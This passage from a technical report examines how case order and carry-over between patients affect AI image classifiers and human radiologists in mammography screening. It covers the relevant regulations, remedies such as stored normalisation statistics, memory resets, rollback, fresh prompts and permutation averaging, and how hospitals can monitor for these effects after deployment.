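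Many reader studies leave a gap of several weeks between sessions, called a washout period. This helps readers forget particular cases, but it doesn't remove other carry-over between sessions or change how one case influences the next within a session.

### Regulations and reporting guidelines

The main regulations require reliable software but don't specify tests for order effects. The texts described here date from 2025 or earlier, and regulators revise them often.

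The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 impose a similar requirement, taken from an older EU directive. Neither provision mentions case order, compute batches or clearing a program's memory between patients. Repeatability is also a weaker condition than independence from other patients, and a locked program can still retain information from one patient to the next.

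The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing adaptation during use. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This covers a feedback loop like the one in which a network gradually stopped finding tumours, if the network learns from its own outputs. The Act doesn't require developers to test the system with patients in shuffled order.

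In the United States, manufacturers generally need a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already authorised a plan that covers the change. This requirement limits unplanned updates to a model's weights. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on clinical studies of computer-assisted detection in radiology recommends randomisation and a gap of at least four weeks between sessions in which readers see the same cases. These measures reduce bias in comparisons of reading with and without the software, but they don't test whether one patient's image affects the next patient's result.

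STARD-AI, CLAIM and DECIDE-AI are guidelines on what researchers should report in a paper. They do not set conditions for selling a device, although a journal may require them. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and builds on an earlier guideline, under which papers should give enough detail to repeat the test. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging and includes items on the model, its training and any analysis of its robustness. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluation and includes changes made to the system during the study and their timing.

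None of the three checklists appears to have a separate item for the order of cases, the make-up of compute batches during use, or whether the program's state was cleared between patients. A thorough test description could cover all of this under the general items, but a paper could also satisfy the checklists without making clear whether its classifier used stored or current-batch statistics.

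## Ways to correct order effects

The right remedy depends on how other images affect the result. Clearing a program's memory does not help if a layer still normalises each image using statistics from the current compute batch, and randomising the reading order does not help if the prompt contains another patient's report. The table lists the main options for models.

| Source of the effect | Remedy | Main cost | Effect on dependence |
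|---|---|---|---|
| Current-batch normalisation | Stored mean and variance | Poorer fit to a new scanner | Removes it |
| Current-batch normalisation | Layers that normalise each image by itself | Retraining and new validation | Removes it |
| Memory of earlier frames | Reset between patients | No history for the first frames | Removes it if the reset is complete |
| Test-time adaptation | Return to the original weights after each patient | Little data to adapt to | Removes it |
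| Test-time adaptation | Limits and rollback | Regular checks and some rescoring | Reduces it |
| Earlier patients in the prompt | Fresh context for each patient | Longer prompts overall | Removes it |
| Order of one patient's images | Average over every order | Many runs | Removes it |
| Order of one patient's images | Average over some orders | Several runs | Reduces it |

### Normalisation without other patients

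Using stored values in batch normalisation adds no computation when the network runs, but they differ from the batch values the network was trained with.

Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, measured how much this mismatch can reduce accuracy. He trained a network to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. With random training batches of 32 images, its accuracy on new photographs was 78.3%. When he filled each batch with pairs of images from the same class, accuracy fell to 67%. The network had apparently learned to rely on the pairing, because its accuracy rose to 76.5% when the test batches also contained pairs and the network used those batches' statistics for normalisation. A medical network might learn a similar dependence if its training batches contained several views of each patient.

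Ioffe's method corrects the batch-normalised value during training so that it equals the stored-value result. If *μ*_B and *σ*_B are the batch's mean and standard deviation, and *μ* and *σ* are the running averages, then

(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* = *r*(*x* − *μ*_B)/*σ*_B + *d*,

where *r* = *σ*_B/*σ* and *d* = (*μ*_B − *μ*)/*σ*. In the earlier example, a feature value of 6 became −0.5 in a batch with mean 7 and standard deviation 2. With a stored mean of 5 and the same standard deviation, *r* is 1 and *d* is 1, so the corrected value is 0.5, as it would be in use. With this correction, the network trained on paired images reached 78.5%. The method requires retraining, so it can't repair a finished product.

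A simpler option for a hospital with a new scanner is to have the classifier's manufacturer recalculate the stored normalization values once, from a large sample of that scanner's images, and then freeze them. If a feature's standard deviation between images is 2, the mean of 2,000 images varies by about 0.04, compared with 0.7 for a batch of eight. Every later patient then gets the same constants, although someone would still have to recheck the classifier's accuracy and threshold.

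Layers that normalise each image separately also remove the dependence, but they can discard useful information, such as how dense a breast is overall. Gong and colleagues use a compromise that keeps the stored values unless an image is clearly unusual, and then adjusts them using only that image. Suppose the stored mean is 5, the standard deviation is 2 and the feature map has 64 positions. An image's average should then vary by about 2/√64, or 0.25. The layer ignores differences of up to four times that, or 1. If an image averages 5.8, the layer uses the stored mean of 5. If it averages 8, the difference of 3 exceeds the limit by 2, so the layer raises the mean to 7.

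To correct rounding differences, the software can make every compute batch the same size by adding blank images to the last batch, or it can process each image alone, which is slower.

### Resetting memory and limiting adaptation

A program that stores information from earlier frames should return to its starting state before each new patient. A complete reset clears the recurrent state, the list of recent frames, the findings being tracked and any learned brightness setting. A change in the examination number should trigger the reset, because staff may forget to press a button.

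The cost should be small, because the program works without a full history only for the first frames of each recording.

Order effects are harder to limit in test-time adaptation, because its purpose is to learn from earlier images. Gong and colleagues reduce these effects by updating only about 0.02% of a typical network's adjustable numbers and by learning from a memory of 64 images, which is kept balanced between the predicted classes. On the corrupted photographs described earlier, their method had an error of 21.1% on the class-clustered stream, compared with 36.2% for the best existing method. Its error on the shuffled stream was 17.6%, so order still made a difference of 3.5 percentage points. The balancing would also work badly in screening, because most of the images it kept as cancers would be false alarms.

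Rollback can limit how long a bad update lasts. Each night the program would score a fixed set of images with known diagnoses, save a copy of itself if the results were good, and return to the last good copy if they weren't. The set should include images from the scanner in use, because a network can do well on one scanner and fail on another. Rollback doesn't correct reports that have already gone out, so the clinic would also have to rescore every patient scored since the last good copy was saved. Only resetting the program to its original weights after each patient fully removes the effect of patient order, but the program then has just one patient's images to learn from.

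### Fresh contexts and a standard order

Starting a new conversation for each patient keeps other patients' images and answers out of a vision-language model's prompt. Because the new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones, the software has to send the instructions, any worked examples and the patient's own earlier scans each time. The clinic must also switch off any memory feature that carries information between conversations.

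Giving each case a fresh context doesn't remove order effects within the case. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) started a new session for every trial, and the order of the evidence still changed the models' answers.

If the order has no medical meaning, the software can put the material in a standard order before passing it to the model. The same material then produces the same prompt, whatever order the user chose. This takes almost no effort, but the answer still depends on which standard order the designers picked.

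Accuracy can guide the choice of where to place images relative to the text. *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, by Gan, Song and colleagues, tested four openly available models with images at different points in the text. Accuracy was highest when the images came first, somewhat lower when they came last, and lowest when they were in the middle.

Their own remedy keeps the user's order but also runs the model with the images first. For each next word, the program takes the ten or so candidates that are most probable under the user's order and scores them by

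(1 − *β*) × log-probability in the user's order + *β* × log-probability with images first.

The method needs no retraining, but it processes two contexts for every answer. Gan and colleagues report that with it, text-first prompts matched or beat image-first prompts on several difficult general benchmarks. The method reduces the order effect but doesn't remove it, because the candidates always come from the user's order. For a clinic that controls its own software, always putting the image first would be simpler.

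### Averaging over several orders

Suppose a model receives three images of one patient in an order that has no medical meaning. Three of the six possible orders give cancer probabilities of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.47, and the threshold for recall is 0.50. The mean is

(0.42 + 0.55 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.48,

so the program gives a single decision, which is not to recall. But one order would have led to a recall, and that is a good reason for a person to review the case. A program that saves only the mean loses this warning.

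Running the other three orders could also change the decision. If they averaged 0.53, the mean of all six would be 0.505, and the program would recall the patient.

Averaging over every order avoids this problem. For *n* images, the average is

*F* = (1/*n*!) Σ *f*(*π*),

where *π* runs through all *n*! orders and *f*(*π*) is the model's score for that order. If someone submits the images in a different sequence, the same *n*! scores appear in the sum, only rearranged. *F* therefore can't change, apart from rounding, as long as the model always gives the same score for the same input.

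Each sample of orders may leave out different ones, so the average can change from sample to sample. The three scores above have a standard deviation of about 0.066, so an average of ten random orders would typically vary by about 0.02 if there were many possible orders. The exact method takes 6 runs for three images, 120 for five and 40,320 for eight.

A score that doesn't depend on order can still be wrong. If the model overrates the risk in every order, the average will also be too high. Averages also vary less than single scores, so a threshold chosen for single scores may need adjusting. If the prompt contains another patient's case, that case influences every run, so averaging can't remove its effect.

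### Telling the model to ignore order

Adding an instruction to the prompt is easier than any of these methods, but the evidence that it works is poor. In the Facet-Probe audit, rewording the prompt helped only one model on one kind of task, and Bessis and colleagues' results were no more consistent.

Researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had a section suggesting guilt and a section suggesting innocence, and the model rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. Both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating section came last. The researchers then tried three sets of instructions, with 720 trials per model for each set. The baseline figures below are averages calculated from the published means.

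| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order effect without special instructions | about 1.5 points | about 0.4 points |
| Change when told to act as an impartial legal expert | −0.19 (p = 0.075) | +0.03 (p = 0.62) |
| Change when told to reason carefully | −0.32 (p = 0.003) | +0.07 (p = 0.28) |
| Change when also told to be ready to justify the rating | −0.16 (p = 0.12) | +0.39 (p < 0.0001) |

In one study, telling the model to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about a fifth but made no measurable difference for GPT-5.2. Telling it to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled GPT-5.2's effect. No instruction eliminated the effect in either model. The study used legal text and did not ask the models to write out their reasoning, so other instructions might work better with medical images. But an instruction that works for one model may be useless or harmful in the next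 version, so a clinic would have to repeat the test after every update.

### Reading order, pauses and position on the screen

Remedies for human readers have much less direct evidence behind them, because most come from laboratory findings about when the pull is strongest.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Opposite orders for two readers | Tested in routine screening, with no difference in cancers detected or women recalled |
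| Separate random order for each reader | Common in reader studies, not tested as a change to clinical lists |
| Separating similar lesions | Inferred from laboratory experiments |
| Short pauses between cases | Inferred from laboratory experiments |
| Moving the image on the screen | Inferred from laboratory experiments |
| Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's | Tested in reader experiments, not in routine care |

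Giving each reader a separate random order makes two readers less likely to see the same case before a given image, so their errors are less likely to coincide. Each image can still affect how a reader judges the next. The CO-OPS trial tested opposite orders for the same purpose, and its null result suggests that the gain in ordinary screening is small at best.

Pauses might help because the pull in the radiologists' experiment lasted only about ten seconds. Adding 12 seconds after every woman would lengthen a 20-minute batch of 40 by eight minutes. Pausing only after women whom the reader recalls would add less than half a minute, since a typical batch contains one or two. But the radiologists saw another lesion during those seconds, so the new lesion, rather than the wait, may have ended the pull. Longer breaks may also lead to unnecessary recalls, because readers tend to recall more women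 at the start of a batch without finding noticeably more cancers.

Manassi and colleagues suggest showing successive mammograms at different places on the screen, since the pull weakens with distance. The lesions in their study were at most 8.8 degrees apart, and they cite earlier research in which the pull extended to 10 or 15 degrees or more. At their viewing distance of 57 centimetres, 15 degrees is about 15 centimetres, so a workstation with two large displays might have enough room. But the pull did not weaken with distance when students did the same task, and readers may rely on a fixed layout to compare the left breast with the right, so changing it could introduce new errors.

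### Separating similar cases

Software could also reorder the list so that similar lesions don't follow one another. This should reduce attraction, but it could remove a benefit of adaptation, which may depend on seeing several breasts with similar tissue in a row. AUC rose slightly when Gommers and colleagues sorted mammograms by density, and a list that alternated dense and fatty breasts might lose that gain.

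In ordinary screening, separating lesions can help only a little. At a recall rate of 3.2%, if cases arrive in random order, both women in a neighbouring pair will be recalled in about one pair in 1,000, or once in 25 batches of 40. Mixing tissue types would affect the other 999 pairs as well. Separating lesions makes more sense on a triaged list, where software has put the most suspicious examinations together.

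It may be possible to order mammograms so that density changes gradually while still separating similar lesions, by moving a case only when its lesion resembles the one before, though no one has tested such a list. The software would have to find the lesions first, and a reader who knew the rule might take an out-of-place mammogram as a hint that it contained something suspicious.

### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's

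*Bias by Necessity* (2026) offers some laboratory support for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. Participants estimated a value after reading background information and seeing an anchor, a number that could bias the estimate. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first and 68% when it came after the information, so the later anchor had less influence. The experiment supports showing the image before the AI's advice, but it didn't test the effect of writing down an answer first, because participants didn't record an opinion before seeing the anchor.

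Recording a first opinion might even make later advice more influential. Bessis and colleagues compared their models with Polish lawyers, judges and laypeople who had rated the same criminal cases in an earlier experiment. People who gave only a final rating rated guilt 0.8 points higher when the incriminating evidence came last. Among those who also gave a rating halfway through, the difference was 1.8 points. If radiologists responded the same way, recording a first opinion would increase the effect of whatever came next, including wrong advice. This is speculative, because reading legal evidence is very different from reading a mammogram.

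### Correcting a reader's scores afterwards

A hospital could try to remove the influence of earlier cases from readers' scores instead of changing how people read. In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) observe that people can't use a rating scale as an absolute measure and instead rely on reference points from recent experience. If this influence is regular enough, a statistical model can estimate and subtract it.

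Take the earlier formula for a score *y* that the previous image pulls toward itself,

*y* = (1 − *b*)*s* + *bs′*,

where *s* is the score the current image should get, *s′* is the true score of the previous image and *b* is the strength of the pull. Solving for *s* gives the correction:

*s* = (*y* − *bs′*) / (1 − *b*).

If *b* is 0.13, the previous image's score is 90 and the reader gives the current image 55.2, the corrected score is (55.2 − 11.7)/0.87 = 50.

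The result depends heavily on *b*. If the previous image actually repels this reader's judgments, so that *b* is −0.13, the reader would give the same image 44.8. A correction that assumed +0.13 would lower this to 38.0, more than doubling the error. The analyst therefore has to estimate the direction and size of the effect for each reader and how it varies with similarity and time, and determine whether it comes from the previous image or the previous answer. Even for one reader, a single value of *b* may be wrong if the effect alternates between attraction and repulsion.

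A correction can also remove real clustering of disease. Suppose a list includes a run of women from a high-risk clinic, and the reader scores everyone correctly with no order effect. Neighbouring scores will still be similar. An analyst who mistakes this similarity for an order effect might subtract 0.3 times the amount by which the previous score exceeds the overall average of 20. If a high-risk woman with a correct score of 50 follows one with a score of 40, this would lower her score to 44. With a threshold of 45, the correction would cancel a justified recall. Estimating *b* from lists in random order avoids this error, because high-risk women then don't follow one another more often than expected by chance.

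The analyst should test the correction on new sessions, because a model with several adjustable parameters will almost always fit the data used to set them. Individual cases held back from the same session are not a fair test, because they were read in the same mood and state of fatigue and come from the same mix of patients. The analyst should compare the corrected scores with an independent standard, such as biopsy results, rather than with the reader's other scores. The true level of suspicion in a mammogram is much harder to establish than the sizes of the circles that workers judged in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, which the researchers knew exactly.

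A yes-or-no decision has no score to adjust. If there is a score and the correction moves a case across the threshold, sending the case for another reading would be safer than automatically changing the reader's report.

### Monitoring after deployment

A correction for an order effect can stop working after a software update, a new scanner or a change in the worklist. To investigate the effect later, a hospital needs to reconstruct what the program and the reader had already processed.

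For each result from software, the log should contain:

- the exact image and the raw score, as well as the decision and the threshold
- the time, the compute batch and the other images in it
- the version of the program and its weights, and whether it used stored or current-batch statistics
- the time of the last memory reset
- the full prompt, if the program is a vision-language model.

For readers, the log should contain the order of the list, when each case was opened and closed, the first opinion if there was one, the advice and when it appeared, and the final decision. The hospital can add biopsy results and later cancers as they become known. Full prompts and images contain patient information, so the hospital also needs rules about who can see the log and how long to keep it.

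If software is supposed to be stateless, the hospital can check it each day by scoring a fixed set of reference images and rescoring a random sample of recent patients' images one at a time, using the same software version and settings. The scores should match the originals except for rounding. The hospital should review any larger difference, even if no decision changes, and one reversed decision is enough to justify rescoring other patients' images from the same period. Detecting rare failures takes a larger sample. If order reverses one decision in 200, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one reversal, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance.

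A program that adapts can't pass this test, because its scores are meant to change. The hospital should instead set limits in advance on the program's accuracy on the reference set and on the share of patients it flags. A program that normally flags 3% of patients should flag about 30 in 1,000, and chance alone would rarely take that number below 14 or above 46. If the number falls outside that range, the hospital should pause updates until someone has found the cause, which might be a real change in the patients or a collapse in which the network stops finding tumours altogether.

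Human readers vary too much for a single changed decision to show an order effect. A screening unit that reads 3,000 women a month and recalls 4% of them should expect its monthly recall rate to stay between about 2.9% and 5.1% if nothing has changed. A rate outside those limits should prompt a review, as should a shift that coincides with a new sorting rule or a new version of the AI software. Detecting a one-percentage-point effect of the preceding case takes about 78,000 readings, which is more than two years of work for that unit if one reader sees each woman.
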